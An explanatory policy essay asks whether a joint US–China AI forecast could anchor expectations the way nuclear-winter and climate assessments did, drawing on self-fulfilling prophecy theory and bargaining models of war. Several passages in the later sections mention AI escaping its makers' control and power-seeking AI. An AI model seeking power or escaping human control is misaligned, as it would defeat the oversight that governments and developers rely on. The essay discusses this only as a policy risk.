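# Physical-science assessments and AI forecasts: what changes when the forecast's readers decide the outcome

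## Physical assessments, AI forecasts and predictions that change their own subject

An assessment is an organised expert review of what researchers know about a question, written for decision-makers. Governments have used assessments of the ozone layer and climate change when negotiating treaties. According to some accounts of the Cold War, research on the climatic effects of nuclear war also gave Washington and Moscow a shared understanding of what both stood to lose.

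Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) might serve the same purpose. If experts from rival states, above all the United States and China, jointly produced and endorsed one forecast, their governments could plan for the same future and might find it easier to agree on limits. The comparison has a weakness, because an AI forecast can change the outcome it predicts, while a paper about soot doesn't change how much sunlight soot blocks. The pace of AI depends on what companies spend and what governments permit, and the people who make those choices read the forecasts.

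### Three kinds of claim

A nuclear winter study estimates how the climate would respond to the smoke of a nuclear war. Studies in the 1980s warned that a large exchange could put enough soot into the upper atmosphere to keep much of the sunlight from reaching the ground. The US Congress ordered a new review in 2021, which led to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that Congress wanted to know the atmospheric effects, aside from fallout, of plausible wars ranging from small regional ones to exchanges between major powers. The committee set out four scenarios, the smallest a single detonation, and worked along the causal chain from burning material to smoke to climate. The National Academies reported major uncertainties at every stage, all of which concern what would follow from a given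 war, not whether anyone would start it.

Climate assessments have a similar form. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published an assessment of the physical science. Its best estimate was about 1.4°C of warming by the end of this century, relative to the late nineteenth century, if the world cuts emissions to net zero around 2050, and about 4.4°C if emissions roughly double by then. The panel did not estimate which path governments would choose. Climate scientists call such statements projections. They are a kind of conditional forecast, which is a statement of what will happen if people make a particular choice, with no claim about whether they will make it.

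Most AI forecasts give a date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI forecasts for RAND, a US research organisation. Language models drafted most of the text under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised it. In the latest large expert survey it covers, from 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. By early 2026, forecasts from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate from computing power centred on the 2030s for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Some leaders of AI companies expected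 it within one to four years.

The survey asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but it did not specify how much companies would invest or what laws governments would pass. Each respondent had to guess at those, so a date like 2047 combines these guesses with a judgement about the technology.

### How a forecast can change what it predicts

The standard illustration is a bank run. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a fictional bank that is sound and flourishing in 1932 when a false rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Those who believe the rumour hurry to withdraw their money, and the lengthening queues convince others. Because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, the bank fails, and the rumour has come true two days after it began.

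Merton, a sociologist, defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. He contrasted a bank, which can fail because its depositors expect it to, with Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction can alter. In another of his examples, two governments become convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, stockpiles grow on both sides, and the expectation of war helps cause it.

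Merton's definition requires that the belief start out false. That suits the case of a solvent bank, but nobody can say whether a forecast of AI in 2030 is false when it is published. The philosophers King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, start from a wider category, the reflexive prediction, which in some way affects the outcome it concerns. Similarly, a forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance that its predicted outcome will happen. It is self-fulfilling if publication makes the outcome more likely and self-defeating if publication makes it less likely. Both are matters of degree, and a forecast can make its outcome more likely without being enough to produce it.

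The philosopher Karl Popper called this influence the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek legend, an oracle warns Laius that his son will kill him. Laius abandons the infant, who grows up among strangers and later kills his father without recognising him. The son would have known his father if the oracle had not warned Laius. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2009) lists Popper's term as another name for Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. King and Mertens apply it to reflexive predictions in general, which is closer to Popper's usage because he included predictions that prevent the event.

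Self-fulfilling forecasts are hard to detect. Biggs's definition requires that at least some of the people involved misread what happened, as when depositors in a bank run see the bank collapse and conclude that it had been unsound all along. King and Mertens argue that such forecasts are hard to correct, because a forecaster normally learns of a mistake when the prediction fails, and a self-fulfilling prediction does not fail. If a forecast of rapid AI progress draws in the investment that then makes progress rapid, the forecaster's record will look excellent, but readers will not be able to tell from the record alone how much of the success came from understanding the technology.

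Self-defeating forecasts have the opposite problem. When people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the warning looks mistaken. Merton mentioned such forecasts only in a footnote, calling them "suicidal prophecy". The best-known modern case is probably the year 2000 computer bug. Many programs stored years as two digits and would confuse 2000 with 1900, and through the 1990s specialists warned of failures in banking, power and transport. Some of the danger was easy to demonstrate. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes how Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant forward to 31 December 1999 and found that the security system would let nobody in or out. Organisations checked and repaired their systems, at a cost of about $100 billion in the United States alone. The date passed with little trouble, and many people decided that the problem had been a myth or a consultants'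 scam.

Thomas credits the repairs, though as the former head of Deloitte's international year 2000 services he had a professional stake in that answer. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, also judged the effort justified, but some of its evidence suggests that repairs may not fully explain the outcome. Projections from late 1998 and early 1999 put the failure rate of embedded chips (small processors inside equipment such as lifts and factory controls) at 2 to 3 per cent, while testing in the last quarter of 1999 suggested 0.001 per cent. The committee also found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising", since it had thought many countries badly prepared. Its explanations included late repairs that outsiders had underestimated and contingency plans that worked better than expected, but it conceded that outsiders had known little about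 how much other countries depended on computers.

So the warning seems to have been partly self-defeating and partly too gloomy. New Year's Day would have been quiet in either case, so separating the two explanations requires evidence about systems that nobody repaired. Chrysler's test supplied that evidence for one factory, and the experience of less prepared countries supplied it, very roughly, for the rest. A conditional warning, such as "unrepaired systems will fail", would have been easier to judge afterwards because it can be tested even when most owners have made their repairs.

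### Two routes from forecast to outcome

A forecast can act on events through readers who change their own behaviour, as Merton's depositors did. It can also act through governments, which change policy because of the forecast and so alter the conditions under which everyone else decides. The philosopher van Basshuysen, in *Performative Power in Science*, takes this distinction from Francesco Guala, who called the direct route "genuine" and the policy route "spurious" performativity. (Performativity is the philosophers' word for the capacity of a theory, model or prediction to alter the thing it describes.)

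The routes are usually hard to separate. Van Basshuysen points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when people began to keep their distance from one another before government orders took effect. In the year 2000 repairs, too, companies tested their equipment because they feared for their own business, while auditors pressed them to show that their critical systems would keep working. The British government also paid for a campaign, Action 2000, whose budget rose from £1 million to £17 million.

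The distinction still matters for comparing AI with the physical sciences. Merton thought that predictions affect outcomes only in human affairs. That is nearly right for the direct route, though van Basshuysen notes many exceptions in biology and health. But predictions in any science can affect outcomes through policy. A climate assessment can lead a government to tax coal, and the tax changes how warm the world gets, though not how carbon dioxide traps heat. The conditional part of the assessment, the warming that follows from a given amount of emissions, stays fixed.

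Forecasts of AI can work by both routes at once. According to Sarma and colleagues, optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent and make regulation seem urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or encourage complacency. Their account of the incentives is plausible, but they do not try to measure the size of the effects. The direction of the effect on policy is also uncertain, because a government convinced that powerful AI is near might restrict it or might subsidise its own companies to build it first.

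A forecast's effect also depends on who makes it. Van Basshuysen observes that if he predicted a bank's collapse, very likely nothing would happen, but the same prediction from an influential economic think tank, carried in the news and backed by prominent economists, might start a run. He calls this capacity to change events performative power. It depends on how many people the forecast reaches, who they are, whether they accept it, and how relevant it is to them. A joint forecast backed by experts from two rival powers would presumably score high on all of these. That makes it attractive, but it also means that an error in it could do more damage than an error in an ordinary paper. Whether forecasters can allow for people's reaction in advance, and so publish a figure that stays correct, is partly a mathematical question.

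### Why rivals' expectations matter

A state in a negotiation compares what the other side offers with what it expects to happen if the talks fail. A government that expects to win an AI race will want large concessions in return for slowing down, but one that expects the race to end in disaster for everyone may want to slow down even without them. Anchoring expectations means giving several parties the same belief about the future, one stable enough that each can plan on the others holding it.

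Writers on AI and war disagree about how much governments understand. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of the case for racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), notes that this case assumes states are well informed about the military advantage at stake, and accepts the assumption for the sake of argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more doubtful, and suggests that policymakers with no concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That disbelief may reduce the risk of conflict, because a government that does not take superintelligence seriously has little reason to attack a rival's AI programme, but such a government will also underestimate the danger of AI that escapes human control. If it became clear that a rival's systems were improving themselves at runaway speed, a nuclear-armed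 state might risk war to avoid falling decisively behind. A forecast that persuaded both governments could therefore frighten them into an agreement or into war.

Governments lack some information because their rivals hide it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight when war destroys lives and resources and there is almost always a settlement both sides would prefer. Part of his answer is that each side has private information, such as its military strength or willingness to fight, and has reasons to misrepresent it. The other part is that a state may be unable to commit itself to keeping the bargain. Powell (2006) explains that a rival is more likely to accept a larger offer, but a state that does not know what its rival would settle for may offer too little and end up at war, or offer more than it needed to.

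Shared uncertainty is ignorance that both sides have in common. In the 1980s, neither superpower knew how much soot burning cities would send into the stratosphere, and neither could have found out by spying on the other. Such uncertainty need not prevent a deal, because two governments that both put the chance of some outcome at one in three can bargain on that basis. A deal becomes harder when they look at the same evidence and reach different odds. Fearon thought that fully rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate, so lasting disagreement must come from something only one side knows. Experience in AI forecasting suggests otherwise, at least for actual people. Sarma and colleagues report that experts with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. If governments disagree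 because they interpret the same evidence differently, a joint study could help even if neither has a secret to reveal.

With AI, however, shared uncertainty and private information are hard to separate. Nobody knows whether present methods will lead to machines that can take over AI research. But Sarma and colleagues note that the most informative evidence on how much AI already contributes to that research is in companies' own productivity figures and research records, which outsiders cannot see. Experts from two countries can pool the evidence each side is willing to show and debate what it means, but this will not reveal what a company or government has decided to conceal. A government that would gain from appearing further ahead or further behind than it is also has a motive to share evidence selectively.

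Opinions differ on whether a joint forecast about AI could still anchor expectations. One view is that it could not anchor them as a physical finding did, because the governments reading it would decide whether it came true. Another is that this overstates the difference, because studies of nuclear winter and climate change also depended on assumptions about what people would do. A third is that a forecast's influence on its readers is a reason to publish it, since both sides can prepare for a future they both expect and, with some luck, steer it.

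## The case that an AI forecast cannot do what a physical finding did

Those who doubt that a joint forecast could anchor expectations can point to four differences between an AI forecast and a finding about smoke or carbon dioxide. An AI forecast predicts the decisions of its own readers. Forecasters have no stable law to extrapolate from, and much of the evidence belongs to companies with a stake in the answer. The most serious difference is probably that an AI forecast can reveal a prize that only one side can win, whereas a physical finding can reveal a harm that both sides would suffer.

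### Readers who decide the outcome

The US and Chinese governments have more influence than almost anyone over the spending and laws that determine how fast AI advances, and they would also be the main readers of a joint forecast. To predict when AI will be able to take over AI research, the experts would therefore have to predict what the two governments will do after reading the forecast.

If the forecast date is 2031 and it alarms both governments into agreeing on limits, the limits push the date back and the governments need a new forecast to plan on. The experts could publish a later date that already allows for the limits, but a later date is less alarming and might not lead the governments to agree on them. The economist Oskar Morgenstern described this regress in economic forecasting.

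A treaty based on nuclear winter doesn't undo its own justification in this way. It may make war less likely, but the smoke from a war would be just as harmful, so the reason for keeping the treaty is as good ten years later as when it was signed. By contrast, a government that inherited an AI treaty would find an old forecast that had not come true, and might conclude, as many people did about the year 2000 bug, that there had never been much of a problem.

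### No stable law to extrapolate from

Past behaviour is a poor guide to future behaviour when people respond to the prediction. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, describe a version of this problem in AI systems that are trained on past data and then used among people. In the usual mathematical description, the world is a fixed set of probabilities for the outcomes of each action in each situation. Once the system is in use, customers, regulators and rival algorithms adapt to it, so those probabilities change even though the physical laws may not. The more a system exploits a pattern in past behaviour, the more reason others have to abandon it.

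Their subject is AI systems in daily use, and an ordinary forecast would provoke a much weaker response than software that sets prices or screens job applicants. But a forecast backed by two great powers is meant to change what governments do. If it succeeds, spending and regulation will depart from the record the forecasters used.

The closest thing AI has to a physical law is a scaling law, a regular relationship between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. Sarma and colleagues rate the continuation of scaling laws as a signal of medium robustness, and specific dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a signal of low robustness. Dates are less robust partly because a scaling law only estimates what a given amount of computing power will achieve, while forecasting a date also requires estimating how much computing power people will buy. Scaling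 laws also depend on researchers choosing to keep using similar designs and training methods.

AI benchmarks also become less useful over time. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to stay hard for years when it appeared in 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent then, against about 90 per cent for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent in 2023, and leading models soon had such similar scores that the test barely separated them. Companies try to score well on well-known tests, and some of the questions leak into the training data, so a higher score may not mean greater ability. Thermometers have errors too, but not for these reasons, because the atmosphere isn't trained to produce particular readings.

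Forecasters also have no record of success. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of AGI against the event. They cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI, in which the experts' dates resembled those of non-experts and those in older predictions that had already failed. They also compare the field to the early years of climate projection, which leaves open the possibility that it could mature. Better models and independent checks would reduce errors about the technology more than errors about decisions that governments have yet to make.

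### Forecasters with a stake in the answer

Researchers anywhere can measure how soot absorbs light, but AI companies keep much of their best evidence private and influence some of the public tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LM Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, but released a substantially different version. Both episodes left forecasters with worse data than they believed they had, though neither shows that AI was progressing more slowly than people thought.

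Companies also have reasons to encourage particular forecasts. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) argues that AI firms gain when investors believe in AGI, and may even gain from safety rules that newcomers would struggle to meet. Defence contractors gain from the fear that China or Russia will reach AGI first. Lindsay thinks AGI has almost no chance of arriving, but the incentives he describes don't depend on that view. They matter for a joint forecast because hopeful and fearful exaggerations both make AI seem more decisive than it may be, so they don't cancel out.

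American and Chinese experts would probably correct each other's biases where their interests conflict, for instance over which country is ahead. But AI companies in both countries benefit from the belief that AI will decide the balance of power and that the rival is close behind, and neither delegation has an obvious reason to challenge that belief.

A government's statements to the panel about its own plans are even harder to trust. Fearon models a state, A, that doesn't know how bad its rival, B, would find a war. B can announce anything without penalty, so A makes the same demand whatever B says, because a timid B would say the same thing as a resolute one. German leaders reasoned this way in July 1914. Germany's secretary of state had already written that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg" when Russia warned that it would not tolerate military measures against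 Serbia.

A government could be more convincing if it showed its evidence, but doing so can give away an advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan knew more about both armies. Fearon argues that Japan could not simply explain this, because the Russians would not have believed a bare claim, and a detailed one might have revealed how Japan planned to win. A country with a new way of training AI would be in a similar position, because the details that would convince a rival would also help it catch up.

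### A common harm or a prize for the winner

Fearon's model of bargaining shows why it matters what a forecast is about. Two states divide something worth 100. If they cannot agree, they fight, the winner takes everything, and both suffer losses from the fighting. With AI, the alternative to a deal could also be an unrestrained race, which costs money and risks accidents and war. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to having no deal.

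Suppose conflict takes 10 from each side, whoever wins. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, so it expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from conflict and will accept no less in a deal. B puts A's chance at only 0.4, so it expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from conflict and will concede at most 50. No division of 100 gives A 60 and B 50, so there is no deal.

In general, A's share has to lie between 100p − c and 100q + d, where p is A's estimate of its own chance, q is B's estimate of A's chance, and c and d are the costs to A and B. A deal exists only if the gap between the two estimates, in points out of 100, is no larger than the sum of the two costs. In the example the gap is 30 and the costs add up to 20, so no deal exists. A study can therefore help by raising the costs that both sides expect or by bringing their estimates closer together.

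| Situation | A's chance, as A sees it | A's chance, as B sees it | Cost to each | Least A accepts | Most B concedes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any study | 0.7 | 0.4 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| A finding raises both costs | 0.7 | 0.4 | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| A joint forecast settles the odds | 0.55 | 0.55 | 10 | 45 | 65 |

A finding such as nuclear winter increases the harm that both sides expect from a war. This opens a wide range of deals, from 30 to 80, even though A and B disagree as much as ever about who would win. Neither has to admit to being weaker than it thought. The argument does not depend on whether the nuclear winter studies had this effect in Washington and Moscow, which is a historical question.

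A joint forecast that changed only the odds would also make a deal possible, though over a narrower range. To reach one, A would have to accept that its chance of winning is 0.55, not 0.7, and might then have to settle for 45 after holding out for 60. Leaders who had promised their public that they would win an AI race would have a strong motive to reject such a forecast.

### When a shared forecast gives a reason to fight

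The examples so far keep the odds fixed, but AI forecasts are mostly about change. Suppose both sides accept a forecast that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 now to 0.8 next year, and each side would still lose 10 by fighting. Next year A will accept no less than 80 − 10 = 70, so B can expect at most 30 if it waits. If B fights now, it can expect 50 − 10 = 40. Because B believes the forecast, it concludes that it does better by fighting now. If it expected the odds to stay even, it would gain nothing by fighting early.

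A would like to avoid a fight by promising B 45 next year. Both would gain, and A would keep 55, more than the 40 it could expect from fighting now. But next year A will be strong enough to break the promise without B being able to enforce it. This is a commitment problem, in which two sides fail to agree because one will later have the power and the motive to break the deal.

Under the general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), bargaining breaks down when what one side could get by fighting rises by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the whole after subtracting what each side could get by fighting now. In the example, the surplus is 100 − 40 − 40 = 20, and A's expected return from fighting rises by 30, from 40 to 70.

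The example leaves out what A could concede immediately. In both Fearon's and Powell's models, the states have a new 100 to divide in every period, so A could give B all of the first 100. That might keep the peace if B cared mainly about the present, but it fails if the states are patient, because one good period does not make up for a long run of bad ones.

Fearon observes that preventive wars happen partly because the two sides agree about their relative power. In his account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it also fears an attack. German leaders before 1914 worried about the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have wished to reassure them by promising restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once its army had grown. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks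 it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

More information can also remove the hope of a deal. Powell describes how British leaders in 1939 grew more confident that they faced an opponent they were unwilling to satisfy. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east.

An AI forecast may predict a large change in the balance of power, which a nuclear winter study need not do. This is particularly likely if the forecast says that AI will soon speed up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become overwhelming. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to exploit such a lead. It concludes that this would be difficult, though perhaps feasible, if rivals were very confident that America would gain a decisive advantage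 and use it against them. Reassurance could work much better on rivals who remained uncertain, which the paper treats as the more realistic case. But a joint forecast is meant to reduce uncertainty, so one that predicted an American lead could make rivals harder to reassure.

There are partial remedies. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers once compensated one another for territorial gains. The equivalent for AI might be sharing advanced chips or capping the leader's computing power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions that advanced AI could help states make binding commitments, but that would be little help to a rival that has to decide whether to act before such AI exists.

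### The reply: a forecast that both would lose control

An AI forecast can also describe a common harm. A credible forecast that an unrestrained race would leave both sides unable to control their AI would raise the costs for both, as the physical finding did in the example. Even a 15 per cent chance of a disaster that left each side 200 worse off would add 30 to each side's expected cost, raising it from 10 to 40. B would also have less reason to act early. It would expect only 10 from conflict now and could get up to 60 by waiting, so it would have a reason to act only if it expected A to take more than 90 next year.

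*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence look worthwhile also make it dangerous. AI that could give one state a decisive military advantage could provoke its rivals to attack and could escape its makers' control. Even if neither happened, it would give the people in charge of it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks and balances to survive. By this argument, governments that believe a forecast of such an advantage should also believe in these dangers.

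*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which harms each state by an amount C. For two evenly matched states, in a contest where a small advantage counts for a lot, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. A finding that raised both governments' estimates of C could therefore turn an unavoidable race into a problem of trust, which diplomacy has some chance of solving.

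Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Yet the paper's model suggests that a forecast meant to slow the race could also encourage it. The parameter σ sets how much chance affects who wins. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, which makes a pause easier to reach. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that certainty encourages racing. If they are right, a joint forecast that superintelligence was coming soon and that nobody could control it would push governments both to race and to pause. Their interpretation is debatable, though, because one state always wins in the equations and σ affects only which one.

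The comparison with nuclear winter is weaker where the harm depends on the skill of whoever wins the race. A country that started a nuclear war could not escape the smoke by being careful. But a government may believe that its own scientists would keep control of a superintelligence and that its rival's would not. A forecast of lost control then gives it another reason to win. The forecast could even become a reason for war, because an attack on a rival's data centres might look more attractive if it would also stop a dangerous machine. The forecast would therefore deter racing more than it deterred fighting.

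The evidence for the danger is also less settled than governments might want before giving up a lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which takes the danger very seriously, quotes a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar. She found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large risk to human survival or that they pose none.

Governments may have an incentive to play down a danger they privately fear, because a state that appears unworried can hold out for more. In the first bargaining example, suppose that only B accepts the finding, so that B's cost rises to 40 while A's stays at 10. The range then runs from 60 to 80 instead of from 30 to 80. This is an argument for making the finding jointly, since a government would find it harder to feign disbelief if its own experts had endorsed the finding.

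### How to tell which kind of forecast governments see

President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites both statements but says China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. American rhetoric may therefore be a poor guide to how Beijing reads the same forecasts.

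Roussel and colleagues see signs that governments increasingly fear a common harm. They cite the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI, and the AI safety institutes that several governments later created. This is fairly weak evidence, because a declaration is easy to sign and a government can fund an institute to test models while also funding work to build them faster.

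Conduct would reveal more, especially where the two readings lead to different choices. A government that sees AI as a prize should be pleased when its own companies pull ahead, while one that fears losing control of AI should worry about a sudden advance at home almost as much as one abroad. The fearful government should also want to share methods of controlling AI with its rival, because an accident in the rival's laboratory would harm both countries. The strongest sign of this fear would be accepting limits on its own companies before its rival did. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that is level with its rival pauses alone only if it rates the harm from losing control very high.

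Internal documents would be better evidence than speeches, since officials have less reason to bluff when they write to one another. Fearon proposed a similar test of whether private information about military strength mattered much. If it did, diplomatic records should show leaders lowering their estimate of their own chances when an opponent stood firm, and he knew of no clear case. For AI, historians could look for officials who cite a forecast and then revise their estimate of either the rival's lead or the risk to everyone.

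Most of those documents will stay secret for decades. Researchers could learn something sooner by showing forecasts to officials in both countries and asking which policies they would support. The forecasts would all give the same date, but some would emphasize the military advantage and others the loss of control. If the warning about control made officials no more willing to accept limits, the reply would be much weaker.

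## The case that physical assessments also depended on human choices

Any calculation of how much a nuclear war would cool the Earth has to assume how large the war would be. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, admitted that no one knew how many warheads the two sides would use. He concentrated on wars of 5,000 to 7,000 megatons (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT), because even most military planners thought that a "small" nuclear war would be almost impossible to contain. One of the best-known physical warnings of the Cold War therefore rested partly on a guess about how commanders would behave during a war.

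One view is that physical assessments and AI forecasts differ only in degree, because both depend on human choices. A nuclear winter study starts with assumptions about decisions on weapons and ends with assumptions about decisions on food, and a climate projection starts with assumptions about decisions on energy. If governments could use those assessments despite the guesses about people, perhaps they could use a joint forecast of AI too.

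### From warheads to harvests

Six steps lead from a decision to use nuclear weapons to the hunger that might follow.

| Step | What people decide | What nature determines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons and targets | How many weapons, how powerful, where and when | Almost nothing |
| Fuel and fire | What cities contain and how well they fight fires | What ignites, how far fire spreads, how much smoke it makes |
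| Smoke in the upper atmosphere | Nothing further | How high smoke rises and how much of it rain removes |
| Climate | Nothing further | The loss of sunlight, the cooling, the change in rainfall |
| Crops | What farmers plant and what supplies reach them | How plants respond to cold and darkness |
| Society | Trade, rationing, hoarding, public order | How much food people need |

*Nuclear Winter* (1983) made the idea famous. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan wrote the paper, which was nicknamed TTAPS after their initials. In many of their simulated wars of several thousand megatons, average daylight could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. They also found that about 100 megatons over city centres could keep the land below freezing for months. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever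 Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), the paper started a fierce debate among scientists and policymakers that lasted the rest of the decade.

The results depended heavily on where the bombs fell. The baseline war used 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on cities and industry. In another scenario, 3,000 megatons hit military targets and, as a deliberately cautious assumption, started no fires. The 100-megaton attack hit only cities and had 2 per cent of the baseline war's explosive power, but it cooled the land about as sharply.

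Levi and Rothman (1985), in *Nuclear Winter: A Matter of Degrees*, examined what that small attack involved. The bombs would have to explode only over the built-up centres of about 1,000 cities, which had more than 500 million inhabitants between them. For this case, the TTAPS group also doubled the density of fuel, doubled the share of each city that counted as its centre and more than doubled the smoke from each tonne burned. Together these changes produced nearly ten times as much smoke from city centres as the baseline assumptions. The finding that a very small war could cause a nuclear winter therefore depended on both an unusual targeting plan and the assumption of smokier fires.

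Weapons designers also influenced the assessments. Sagan explained that inaccurate missiles need powerful warheads that explode at or near the ground to destroy a missile silo, and that such explosions throw up dust. By 1985 both superpowers were building more accurate missiles with more and smaller warheads. A committee of the National Academies therefore left out the 10- and 20-megaton weapons of many earlier analyses and assumed about 25,000 smaller ones with a total yield of 6,500 megatons. Arsenals later shrank a great deal, but the potential smoke did not necessarily shrink in proportion. Physics Today's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (2008) describes a war of 4,400 explosions and 440 megatons that would produce 180 million tonnes of soot, compared with about 225 million tonnes of smoke in the TTAPS baseline.

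The amount of smoke that nuclear explosions produce depends on both human choices and physics. The TTAPS group estimated it by multiplying four numbers. For the outer parts of cities, the group assumed that 228,000 square kilometres would burn, that the fires would consume 15,000 tonnes of fuel per square kilometre, that 4.5 per cent of this fuel would become smoke, and that 75 per cent of the smoke would remain after rain immediately washed out the rest. This gives about 115 million tonnes, roughly half the smoke in the baseline war.

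Levi and Rothman thought that the area burned might be only a quarter as large, because several warheads could hit the same city. One estimate had about 60 aimed at Moscow alone. Burning the full area would probably require each alliance to adopt a policy of destroying virtually all of the other's cities. The area therefore depends mostly on military choices. But Levi and Rothman also gave a factor-of-four range for the fuel, another for the share of it that becomes smoke, and a factor-of-two range for the effect of rain. Including forests and city centres, they put the total at 4 to 318 million tonnes. At this step, uncertainty about fire was probably a bigger problem than uncertainty about military choices.

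A government might choose the month of a war, but once the smoke is in the air, people have no more influence over it. Rain normally clears smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but particles in the stratosphere can stay for years. Soot can also rise because it absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which carries it upward. In one model from the mid-1980s, with 170 million tonnes of smoke, this heating left ten times as much smoke in the air after three weeks as there would have been without it if the war happened in July, and three times as much if it happened in January.

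The amount of sunlight that reaches the ground depends heavily on the amount of smoke. If τ is the smoke's optical depth, a measure of how much light-absorbing material lies overhead, then a fraction e^(−τ) of the light from an overhead sun gets through. The TTAPS baseline smoke, spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, has an optical depth for absorption of about 1.6, which lets through 20 per cent. Half as much smoke would let through 45 per cent, and a tenth as much would let through 85 per cent. These figures ignore scattering, which would dim the light further.

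The cooling is harder to work out. The TTAPS group used a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single average column of air over a planet with no oceans. In the baseline war, temperatures dropped by about 30°C in the first 20 days. The group estimated that oceans would make the drop about 30 per cent smaller in the middle of continents and 70 per cent smaller near coasts, leaving drops of about 21°C and 9°C. In 1986 the atmospheric scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" in *Foreign Affairs*. Their three-dimensional model, which included winds and the heat stored in the oceans, produced a much milder and shorter cooling, which people began to call a "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider still thought it could do great damage to agriculture.

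This revision is a problem for the view that physical assessments and AI forecasts differ only in degree. Thompson and Schneider could keep the amount of smoke from earlier studies and work out its effects in a more realistic atmosphere, without needing a new theory of how wars escalate. The earlier physics turned out to be wrong in important ways, but other scientists could find the errors without first agreeing about the war.

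Sagan reported that a fall of 12 to 15°C would by itself wipe out American wheat and corn, even if farms and government were working normally. Whether people then starved would also depend on human action. He thought the stored grain might be enough to feed the surviving population for more than a year, but the cities held only about a week's food, so people would have to move the grain there, and he expected that mostly they could not.

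### What the 2025 review found uncertain

The National Academies reexamined the same chain in 2025 and found that many of the old assumptions about war no longer applied. Many earlier studies were based on wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than today's arsenals could supply. The committee proposed wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, along with the single detonation. It assumed a country would use only half its stockpile and keep the rest to defend itself against others, whereas some earlier analyses assumed it would use everything.

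The National Academies committee concluded that scientists can simulate the climate relatively well but know much less about how countries would use their weapons, how fires would behave and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Human behaviour dominates the first step in this chain, the use of weapons, and the last, the response of societies. The committee called it a paradox that policymakers most need knowledge where the uncertainty is greatest. Errors also accumulate, because each step uses the results of the one before.

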